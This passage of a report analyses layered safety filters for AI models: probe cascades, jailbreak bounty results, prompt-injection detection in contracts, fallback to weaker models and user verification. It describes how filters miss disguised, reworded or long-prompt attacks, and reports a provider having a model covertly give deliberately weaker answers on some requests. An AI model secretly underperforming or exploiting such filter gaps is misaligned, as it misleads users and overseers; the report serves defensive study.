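where both scores are logits, which are positive when a check considers harm more likely than not. Suppose, as an invented example, that the filter blocks above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the exchange passes. If the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65 and the filter blocks an exchange that the classifier alone would have cleared. The cascade is still flag-only, because the probe can't block anything without the classifier, but the probe's opinion counts in the final verdict as well as in the escalation.

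The team ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which scored exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The full system flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges were not flagged. The 0.05% counts all flags, whether or not they were correct, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as refusals of harmless queries. The system used about 40 times less computation than running the exchange classifier on all traffic. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

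The team also paid red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The results for four systems were:

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
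|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost column is the most convincing. Most of the saving between the last two rows comes from the first stage, which went from costing a third as much as the second stage to costing almost nothing. The rest comes from escalating about half as often.

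The evidence for better robustness is weaker because the counts are so small. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would probably have turned up only one or two vulnerabilities. Even at the last generation's rate, there was about a one in nine chance that testers would find one or none. The team also changed the target questions and the bounty scheme between tests, and the four systems didn't all guard the same model. The results suggest that the final system needs far less compute and is not clearly less robust. In about 1,700 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak for it, meaning one that works on all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty program found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts working outside the program with automated tools found some.

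The last column also doesn't show a steady improvement, since the final system refused more traffic than either of the two before it. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the original classifiers, but their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%.

### DeepMind's probe and Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested a two-threshold cascade for detecting cyberattack requests. A probe scores the user's prompt (they didn't test it on answers), and the filter uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given written instructions, classifies the prompts in between. The simplest version sets the two thresholds at equal distances above and below a single cutoff. They found that choosing the two thresholds separately worked better, which makes sense when one kind of error is worse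 than the other.

On the weighted error measure that the team used to set its thresholds, Flash alone scored 2.04%. The selected probe scored 2.64% at less than one ten-thousandth of Flash's cost. A cascade that deferred to Flash about 8% of the time had a lower error than either. The team also reports beating Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt costs the same to check, that figure and the 8% can't come from the same setting, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The two figures may come from different thresholds, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average, which would matter because some test prompts ran to nearly a million tokens.

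The advantage over Flash is also uncertain. The error bars are wide and overlap at most settings, and the plotted curves come from trying many thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best one look better than it is. A safer conclusion is that the cascade roughly matched Flash at a small fraction of the price. Deferring more cases to Flash than the best amount made the results worse, because Flash's wrong answers then replaced correct ones from the probe.

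The probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, and raised about half as many false alarms on short, harmless security questions. Flash was better at catching attacks that developed over several turns, missing 13.5% compared with 26.3% for the probe.

Both the probe and Flash did poorly on the attacks rewritten as stories. Flash missed 20.7% of them, about half the probe's rate, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.9%. Kramár and colleagues do not report a rate for the cascade, but even if the probe had escalated every one of these prompts, Flash would have missed about a fifth. One probe variant missed only 3.9% but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The team acknowledges that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

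A first stage can also fail when the attacker does nothing clever. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of those placed in very long prompts, because a few suspicious words hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of words. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten neighboring tokens, and it missed only 3.0% of the long attacks. Testing the averaging probe only on short prompts would not have revealed its failure on long ones, and a better second stage would not have caught the attacks it missed.

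### A first stage that checks the topic

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage check for biological threats. A fast classifier first handles the easier question of whether content is about biology at all. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, decides where the content falls in a list of biological threats and whether the user may see it. The system checks user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

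This design is attractive because a small model can recognize biology much more easily than it can recognize a weapons project. The small model doesn't need to tell a student's homework from a plan for an attack, since both go to the reasoning model. The drawback is that the reasoning model, which takes more compute, has to read every biology conversation, whereas Anthropic's probe is meant to pick out the suspicious ones.

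OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content and measured 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision. If a hypothetical 2% of traffic were about biology, the classifier would escalate about 2.6% of all traffic. The reasoning monitor recognized dangerous content with 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision.

Multiplying the two recalls (which gives 80%) is not a sound way to estimate the share of dangerous requests the pipeline catches, because they were measured on different kinds of content. The 96.0% is a share of all biology content in a sample resembling live traffic, most of it presumably harmless. The 83.8% comes from deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor. Recall on ordinary dangerous requests could well be higher, and recall on requests that hide their biology could be lower.

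OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the same two stages were extended to all traffic on the GPT-5 thinking models. It reuses these figures without new tests of the monitor, but adds evidence from red-teaming. In about 380 hours, hired biologists reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which produced specific information that OpenAI considered useful for making a weapon. OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked all three. FAR.AI, an outside group, found one possible route past the whole monitoring system in 80 hours, though the answers obtained that way were much worse.

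When the second stage is slow, developers must also decide what the user receives in the meantime. For flagged API users, OpenAI may hold back the answer until the monitor has finished, or let the model start answering and cut it off if the monitor detects misuse. The first option delays the answer, and the second may let some harmful content through before the cutoff.

### How wide to make the band

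In a two-threshold cascade, a wider escalation band sends more traffic to the more compute-intensive stage and should let fewer attacks through. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off in GuardChain, which has three stages. The first is a list of text patterns, the second is a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor and judges prompts largely by the frequency of words and letter sequences, and the third is a small language model on a graphics processor. The classifier scores each prompt from 0 to 1, and the system escalates prompts whose scores fall within a set distance, or margin, from 0.5. With a margin of 0.15, it blocks prompts that score above 0.65 and passes those that score below 0.35.

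When the test attacks came from the same collections as the training data, widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, only from 0.911 to 0.912 and added less than a millisecond to the average response time. With attacks from five collections absent from the training data, the same change raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573.

Even at the wider margin, the word-based classifier scored 2,307 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks (72.2%) low enough to pass, so the language model never received them. Words missing from the training data carry almost no weight in such a classifier, so an attack written in new words looks like ordinary text. An unsafe prompt can therefore score low because it lacks familiar warning signs. In Punzi and colleagues' terms, the band catches ambiguous cases but can miss novel ones.

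A much wider band would catch more of the attacks, but it would also escalate much of the harmless traffic, which gets low scores too. Majhi and colleagues suggest either a wider margin or a second check before the system accepts a confident pass. They found that the language model alone caught 97.5% of the same attacks. That figure may be too high, because the team appears to have used one trained copy of the model in every test, and its training data may have included the supposedly unfamiliar collections. Another model's F1 on these attacks rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when its training data included them.

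GuardChain also shows how a crude early stage can make a filter less accurate. On familiar attacks, the word-based classifier alone had an F1 of 0.968, but adding the pattern list in front of it lowered it to 0.909. The list decided 18% of prompts before the classifier could score them, and some of those decisions were evidently wrong. The language model at the end could not correct them and raised F1 only to 0.911.

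### General models and specialized filters

The novelty problem is a reason to use a general model for the costly stage. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) simply asked general language models whether a prompt was harmful and compared them with filters sold or published for the purpose. On BELLS, their test of 990 plain prompts and over 5,000 disguised ones, GPT-4 scored highest overall, at 0.926. The best specialized filter, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820, and it runs on an older general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt.

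The gap was largest on direct questions. All six general models caught every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while Llama Guard 4 caught 70%, Lakera 63%, and LLM Guard and Prompt Guard none. Some of these filters look for known tricks rather than dangerous subjects, which makes their low scores less damning. Majhi and colleagues found the reverse problem with Llama-Guard-3-1B, which looks for dangerous subjects and caught none of their jailbreaks. Either kind of filter could be useful alongside other checks, but a provider that used one as its only first stage would miss a whole class of attacks, with no later chance to catch them.

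The BELLS results also have limits, because the test used only single prompts, without answers or longer conversations, and about 30 direct questions per subject. The general models it tested are now old, and it left out the filters that AI companies build for themselves. In the DeepMind tests, a purpose-built probe beat a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and came close to Flash. But that probe reads the activations of a large general model, and Anthropic's second stage is a general model with extra training. Specialized training can work, then, but it seems to work best on top of a model that already has broad capabilities.

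A general model can be a useful second check on itself. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it classified as harmful when asked separately to judge them, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

General models can also fill both stages. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested ways to detect instructions planted in legal contracts to manipulate an AI reviewer. Of 11 specialized filters, four flagged more than 60% of the company's own clean contracts, and several others missed most of the attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better, but it flagged 80% of contracts containing a harmless note addressed to AI systems. When the larger Claude Opus 4.8 checked everything Haiku flagged, those false alarms fell to zero and recall stayed at 90%, at less than a sixth of the cost of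 using Opus on every contract. These rates may not carry over to misuse filters, because planted instructions are a different problem and the test used only 60 contracts for each type of insertion. But the pattern is as expected when the second model checks only what the first one flags. Opus removed Haiku's false alarms but could not recover the attacks Haiku had missed.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

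All of this depends on the stages making different mistakes. Suppose that stage two in the running example, tested on all traffic, would flag 1% of harmless exchanges, or about a million a day. If its false alarms are independent of stage one's, only 5% of them, or 50,000 (the figure in the table), will be among the exchanges that stage one escalates. But the same alarming words could mislead both checks. In the worst case, all million false alarms fall within the escalated traffic, and precision drops from 1.8% to about 0.09%, the same as stage two would achieve alone. Noumi and colleagues make the general point that a cascade effectively becomes a single stage once the errors of its two checks correlate.

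A flag-only cascade misses every attack that either stage misses, so it does slightly better when both stages miss the same ones. If stage one would miss 10 attacks on its own and stage two would miss 50, the cascade misses 50 if all 10 are among the 50, and 60 if none are. Checks that miss different attacks are an advantage only when one can make up for the other's misses, as in a filter that blocks whenever either check flags an attack, or one that combines their scores, as Anthropic's does.

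Cunningham and colleagues compared how their checks ranked about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks. The Haiku classifier's ranking was closer to a smaller text classifier's than to the probe's. Averaging the probe with Haiku stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The team chose the weights for averaging on the same attacks it used for the comparison, so the measured gain is probably too high, but equal weights did nearly as well.

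The word-based classifier and language model tested by Majhi and colleagues complement each other, but some prompts are hard for both. The team reports that only 23% of the two checks' errors overlapped and concludes that they fail on separate inputs, which overstates the case. Each was wrong on only about 4% of the nearly 6,000 prompts, so unrelated errors would have coincided on about nine. An overlap of 23% means somewhere between 50 and 90 shared errors, depending on how the team calculated the percentage. A provider that assumed independence would therefore expect far fewer shared errors than it got.

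The usual way to make checks err differently is to train them on different data. Anthropic trained its probe and classifier on the same kind of synthetic examples, but the probe takes the guarded model's activations as input, while the classifier takes the text. This difference in input seems to have been enough to make their errors usefully different.

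## Choosing what happens to a borderline request

Once the checks have produced a verdict, the provider can refuse the request, hold the answer while another check runs, hand the request to a weaker model, give only the safe part of an answer, or ask users to prove who they are. All of these options make the service worse for honest users in some way, and most don't completely stop dishonest users from getting something useful.

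| Action | What an honest user loses | What a malicious user still gets | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The whole answer | Nothing from this request | The harm is severe and honest uses are rare |
| Delay for a further check | Time | Everything if the second check misses the attack, otherwise nothing | The second check is quick and much more accurate |
| Fall back to a weaker model | The difference in quality between the models | Whatever the weaker model can do | The danger lies in the stronger model's extra skill |
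| Give a safe partial answer | The operational detail | General knowledge, plus any detail the model misjudges | A less detailed answer is still useful |
| Ask for verification | Time, privacy and sometimes access | Nothing, unless they pass the check | Honest and malicious users send the same words |

The server administrator wanted a program to test whether a known flaw left her machine open to attack. A refusal gives her nothing, and a delay makes her wait perhaps half a minute. A weaker model may write the program, possibly with a mistake in it. A safe partial answer, listing the affected versions and how to patch the flaw, may be all she needs. She can get the program by verifying her job, but probably not on the same day.

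### Pricing the options

The cost rule for passing and blocking extends easily to milder actions. Suppose an action costs a harmless user *L*ₐ and leaves a harmful user able to do damage *H*ₐ. At a probability of harm *p*, its expected cost is

(1 − *p*)*L*ₐ + *pH*ₐ.

The table below uses the earlier invented costs for passing, refusing and a slightly harmful fallback, and adds a safe partial answer:

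| Action | Loss to a harmless user | Damage a harmful user can still do | Expected cost at *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass | 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fallback | 0.1 | 100 | 1.10 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.3 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

Passing the request is the best choice up to a probability of about 0.00001, fallback is best from there to 0.0025, and the partial answer is best from there to about 0.034. Above that, the provider should refuse. If it could only pass or refuse, it would switch to refusing at 0.0001. Adding the two milder actions therefore spares many users a refusal, but some users whose requests would otherwise have passed get the fallback instead.

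An action is worth offering only if it has the lowest expected loss for some probability that the user is malicious. If the model included too much detail in partial answers, so that they left 200 units of damage instead of 20, fallback would lead to a lower loss than partial answers for both honest and malicious users.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with fallback as its main response to risky requests. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic also released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with some filters lifted, to a small group of vetted security partners.

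Anthropic's biology filter sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. The company made the filter this broad because it was no longer sure that its earlier classifiers, which blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, were enough against well-funded attackers. Mythos-class models had beaten specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill helps in designing gene therapies and could also help in designing dangerous viruses. Anthropic later wrote that the alternative to the broad filter was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

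Anthropic said that over 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This average doesn't show how fallbacks were distributed among users. If, hypothetically, 2% of sessions were about biology and every one of them fell back, the overall fallback rate could still be well below 5%, even though biologists would hardly ever get the model they chose. A rate per session also can't be read as a rate per request, because one session may contain hundreds of requests.

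Fallback gives a malicious user whom the classifier catches little new help, since Opus 4.8 was already on sale and has its own safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because the classifiers kept sending the work to Opus 4.8. When Anthropic turned fallback off and blocked flagged requests instead, Fable made no progress on the company's offensive cyber tasks. However, nobody tried to evade the filter in those tests, so they show only that it recognizes undisguised attacks.

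Fallback is also more complicated in software than in a chat window. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that developers who use Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs call the model, get a plain refusal unless they turn fallback on. If the classifier is triggered partway through an answer, the user keeps what Fable has written and Opus continues from there, so an attacker can end up with an opening written by the stronger model. If one of several AI agents working together triggers the classifier, only that agent moves to Opus, so quality may drop in just that agent's part of the project.

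### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic limited Fable's help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without giving notice. It feared that Fable would help other developers build powerful AI without matching safeguards. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card, which names the methods as prompt modification (adding instructions to the prompt), steering vectors (pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small number of weights). Fable would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

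*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a backlash began within hours among open-source researchers and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Anthropic apologized the next day and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cyber and biology requests already did.

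*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's argument for hiding the limits. Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, for instance by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company ship quickly with very few false positives.

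That argument is based on the number of false blocks and leaves out how much harm each one does. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question, try another model or complain. A user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may work from it for a week, or abandon a good idea because the answer made it look bad. If such an error does 20 times as much harm as a mistaken visible fallback, the hidden filter does less harm overall only if it makes fewer than a twentieth as many mistakes. The provider also loses most of the complaints that would alert it to those mistakes. Once users know that hidden limits exist, they also have reason to doubt ordinary answers, including the 99.97% that Anthropic never meant to alter.

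Visible limits also have a drawback. Anthropic's spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Some critics accepted visible limits. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but within Anthropic's power and consistent with its views, and objects mainly to the hidden ones. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

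Even when a safeguard is designed to be visible, some users may not know that a weaker model has answered them. Bricken and colleagues note that when the classifier fires before a streamed answer begins, the stream starts with the weaker model's text, and no event marks the switch. A developer can find the switch in the usage record, but the developer's users will learn of it only if the developer tells them. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. Its chart shows a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

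### The August rewrite

Two months after launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology filter. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution (its list of permitted and restricted content) to describe harmless uses in much more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology, and help clinicians with more of their work.

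Requests that Anthropic considers dual use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, were still redirected to a fallback model. By then that model was the newer Opus 5, so users who didn't get Fable's answer lost less than they had in June. Even so, Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The announcement's diagram divides content into four kinds: clearly harmful, dual use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. Anthropic blocks the first two, plus part of the third as a safety margin. The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes and for attackers who make a dangerous task look slightly more innocent than it is. Without the margin, a small disguise would be enough to get a dual-use request past the filter. At launch the margin covered nearly all of biology, and the update made it much thinner.

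Anthropic counts a false positive when its classifier fires on content outside the restricted topics, which is slightly different from a false block. If an honest virologist asks about a restricted topic and her question goes to Opus 5, the classifier has followed its rules, so Anthropic doesn't count an error. It is still a false block as this report uses the term, because she gets a worse answer. Even a classifier that followed its rules perfectly would produce many false blocks.

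The announcement also doesn't give the rate of false passes, which matters more than the 85% reduction. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Suppose the old filter caused a million harmless biology fallbacks a day and the new one causes 150,000. Under the invented figures above, removing 850,000 fallbacks gains 85,000 units. Each harmful request that now reaches Fable instead of the fallback model loses another 9,900 units, so nine extra ones a day would cancel the whole gain. The new classifier may well have avoided this, since retraining can make a classifier better at telling requests apart as well as more permissive, but a drop in fallbacks alone doesn't show whether it got better or only more permissive.

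The body of the announcement gives only the relative reduction and doesn't support press claims that the safeguards affect "0.05% of queries". Anthropic's probe-and-classifier cascade flagged the same share of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, but that was a different system, so its flag rate doesn't show how often Fable falls back.

### Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

In Anthropic's newer models, fallback depends on the subject as well as on the model's general ability. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* with its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5.

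| Model in use | Offensive cyber | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Outright block |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Outright block |

Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable at long biology research tasks that could lead to significant risk, so Opus 5 answers biology questions under safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so its dual-use biology questions go to Opus 5 instead. A virologist who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may therefore still get answers from Opus 5. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 is too capable to be the fallback, so the older Opus 4.8 is the fallback for all these models.

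Anthropic blocks distillation attempts outright on the Opus models, such as prompts that ask the model to repeat its reasoning word for word. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but a weaker model's reasoning can still be useful training data for a competitor, and few honest users need a verbatim copy. Users can still ask the model to explain an answer.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory, so a paper that a user has uploaded but not discussed can trigger a switch to a weaker model. The conversation stays on that model until she switches back, and the old request may then trigger the classifier again. If she turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and she can either edit her message or send it to the weaker model. This takes a little longer but avoids an unwanted change of model.

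### OpenAI's rerouted Codex requests

OpenAI had already run into the problem of unnoticed fallback in February. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) introduced a coding model, the company's first model to launch with a "High" rating for cyber capability under its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks.

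The switch showed up in API logs, and OpenAI didn't set out to hide it, but at first only an early test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice. The delay left some users little better off than if the safeguard had been invisible. In the Hacker News thread *Ask HN*, a paying user wrote that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different one afternoon. He turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. In another message in the thread, a user complained that the rerouting had come back even though they were verified.

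In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quotes a statement, apparently from OpenAI, that attributes the rerouting to the cyber checks. The statement promises notices in every Codex product and directs users to a verification page to regain access. According to a second-hand account, a bug had wrongly flagged some users, and OpenAI had since fixed it. Both explanations could be true, because a bug in the flagging would also have triggered the rerouting. The complaints show that the problem was real, but not how many people it affected. OpenAI expected the measures to affect only a very small portion of traffic.

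Rerouting could also apply to a whole account. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains that after repeated flags, all of a user's requests went to the weaker model until the user joined the verification program or the restriction expired. This helps against attackers who split a task into harmless-looking pieces, but it also restricts people whose normal work resembles an attack.

Suppose an account loses the stronger model after three flags in a week, and two honest developers each send 200 requests that week. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of a security specialist's requests and 0.1% of an ordinary programmer's, and the errors are independent, the specialist has about a 76% chance of losing access and the programmer about one in 900. The specialist's requests are wrongly flagged at 20 times the programmer's rate, but the specialist is nearly 700 times as likely to lose access.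 OpenAI said in the same documentation that it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

Account-level measures are still in use, however. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the current rules for companies that build on its API. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its more cyber-capable models. A company that labels each of its users with a separate identifier may lose access only for the user in question, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, one user's activity may interrupt service for all of the company's users.

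### Holding the answer for another check

OpenAI added a delay for GPT-5.6. If a cyber or biology request needs an additional safety check, the user sees a message saying that it may take extra time. If the check clears the answer, the user gets it from the model they chose; otherwise, they see that the content can't be shown. They can also retry with Luna, a faster and less capable version of GPT-5.6 that doesn't use these extra checks. This lets the user, who knows how urgent the task is, decide between waiting and accepting a weaker answer. OpenAI states that this control won't silently switch models.

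Delay is the best option for an honest user whom the second check will clear, because she loses only time. Against an attacker, delay protects only as well as that check does. If the check wrongly clears the attacker, he gets the strong model's full answer, which a fallback would have withheld.

Short waits also add up across users. In the running example's cascade, stage one escalates about 5 million exchanges a day. If each user waited 20 seconds for stage two, they would lose about 28,000 hours a day in total. If a false block wastes an hour of a professional's time, as assumed earlier, that equals the time lost to 28,000 false blocks, more than half of the 50,000 that stage two itself produces. A two-second check would take a tenth of the time. The provider should therefore make a large group of users wait only for fast checks, and keep slower checks for the few cases that remain.

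OpenAI can also apply the delay to an entire account. After an account sends many potentially risky cyber or biology requests, OpenAI may check every request it sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, including unrelated ones. New risky activity extends the period of checks. This is milder than moving the whole account to a weaker model, since the user keeps the better answers, but it may also slow down all of a security worker's other work.

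### Safe-completions

With all the actions so far, the user either gets the answer or doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes another approach, called safe-completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its output within the safety rules. Earlier models learned to answer a request fully or refuse it, depending on whether the prompt was acceptable. That works for openly malicious prompts but badly for dual-use ones, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may be dangerous.

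This approach removes some of the need to guess who is asking. The administrator and a thief may both learn that a flaw exists, how serious it is and how to fix it, but neither gets a working attack. The approach also suits a filter that reads the answer together with the prompt, because the filter no longer needs to block an alarming question that gets a safe answer. OpenAI reported that the model was safer on dual-use prompts, failed less severely when it did fail, and was more helpful overall. These are the company's own comparisons, and they don't measure how much an attacker could assemble from many safe answers.

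Safe-completions work best for people who need the least detail. A manager deciding whether to patch tonight may get a sufficient answer, but a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, needs the part that the model leaves out. For the tester, a partial answer may be no more useful than a refusal. Asking for less can sometimes help. When a GPT-5.6 request fails, OpenAI advises users to focus on preventing or repairing a problem and to omit exploit details they don't need, though it warns that rewording doesn't change whether a request is allowed.

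### Evidence about the user

Refining the answer does not reveal the penetration tester's intentions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone planning to fix them or to exploit them. Trusted access loosens the filter for users whose identity and purpose the provider has verified, since a verified employer is much harder to fake than a typed claim of authorization.

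How much verification helps depends on who can pass it. Take a flagged request with a 1% chance of being harmful, and suppose that 60% of the honest people who send it can verify themselves, but only one attacker in 200 can. Among verified senders, the odds of harm fall from 1:99 to

(1 × 0.005) : (99 × 0.6), or about 1:11,900.

This probability is just below 0.0001, the threshold under which passing the request has a lower expected loss than refusing it, so the provider should pass it. If one attacker in 100 could get through the check, the odds of harm would be about 1:5,900, and the provider should refuse again. A check that even a few attackers can get through may therefore be of little use for very dangerous requests. Among senders who don't verify, the chance of harm rises to about 2.5%, though nearly all of them are still honest.

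OpenAI's current program, Daybreak, requires individual users to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is signing in. Existing individual users have also needed the key since October 1, 2026. OpenAI probably requires it in addition to the identity check because a verified account is worth stealing. The first tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The more powerful Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has the higher tier, Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval for the organization. Approved users may still have a request blocked, delayed or sent to a fallback model if it looks offensive or too ambiguous.

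Anthropic divides its programs by subject. Security professionals with a defensive purpose can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, and organizations doing legitimate life sciences research can apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program. Organizations already using Opus 4.8 through the cyber program can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but the program doesn't offer Opus 5.5. Fable 5 has less restricted counterparts for vetted users, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that the company kept this two-version arrangement in September. Both companies thus ask for more evidence, or withhold looser filtering, as the model becomes more capable.

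### Privacy, exclusion and delay

The obvious objection to trusted access is privacy. A user has to attach her legal identity to an account that may hold the most sensitive details of her work, such as unpatched flaws in her employer's systems. Many security researchers have good reasons to avoid that. OpenAI acknowledged in February that its program might not suit everyone and gave this as a reason for moving towards request-level checks. Verification also doesn't necessarily reduce what the provider stores, since Trusted Access doesn't by itself entitle a company to immediate deletion of its data.

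Exclusion is harder to fix because it follows from the evidence that providers accept. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI doesn't approve anyone whose verification shows they are under 18. The Life Sciences Verification Program serves organizations, which leaves out independent biologists. People excluded this way are harder to check, but not necessarily more dangerous than those who qualify. If an account remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. In the example above, a provider that treated missing verification as suspicious would be right on average, but roughly 40 out of 41 people in the group it acted against would be honest. Fallbacks and safe partial answers matter most to this group, because a refusal would leave them without any help.

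Verification is also slow for defenders responding to an emergency. Helton waited a few days for approval, whereas the Hugging Face responders needed help within hours. Users who get approved in advance can still lose access when they need it. OpenAI removed some individual Daybreak Blue users after a technical error in its verification process and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Someone who loses every sign-in method but has a saved recovery key must wait 48 hours before completing account recovery.

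Providers can remedy some of this by verifying likely defenders before they need help, and by verifying organizations so that access doesn't depend on one person's account. A hospital's security team can get verified when there is no incident to handle, but a small company that has never had a breach probably won't think to do so, and may well make its first request during one.

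## Deciding which cases people review and how many they can handle

Many users will never apply for verification, and some requests stay ambiguous even when the provider knows who sent them. A reviewer can read the whole conversation, look at the account's history and decide whether to lift a restriction or add one. But each review takes minutes, and even a small share of 100 million exchanges a day is a lot of cases.

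### What full review would take

In the running example, whose figures are all invented, the cascade flags about 51,000 exchanges a day, of which 940 are harmful. Suppose the filter has already refused or downgraded these requests, and reviewers look for accounts that need further action and for honest users whom the filter has wrongly restricted. At five minutes a case, one person clears 96 cases in an eight-hour shift with no breaks, so the provider needs about 530 people on duty every day. If each person works five days a week, the provider must employ about 740, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

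With only 60 reviewers on duty, the provider clears 5,760 cases a day and falls behind by about 45,000 a day. If reviewers always take the oldest case, the wait grows by almost nine-tenths of a day every day. After a month they are opening cases that are nearly four weeks old, and after 100 days the cases they open are nearly three months old.

A review team sized for the average day has no spare capacity to work through a surge in flags. If 550 reviewers can clear 52,800 cases a day, a single day with 60,000 flags creates a backlog of 7,200 that takes four normal days to clear. With 530 reviewers, the backlog never clears. A news event, a faulty classifier update or an attacker flooding the queue could cause such a surge.

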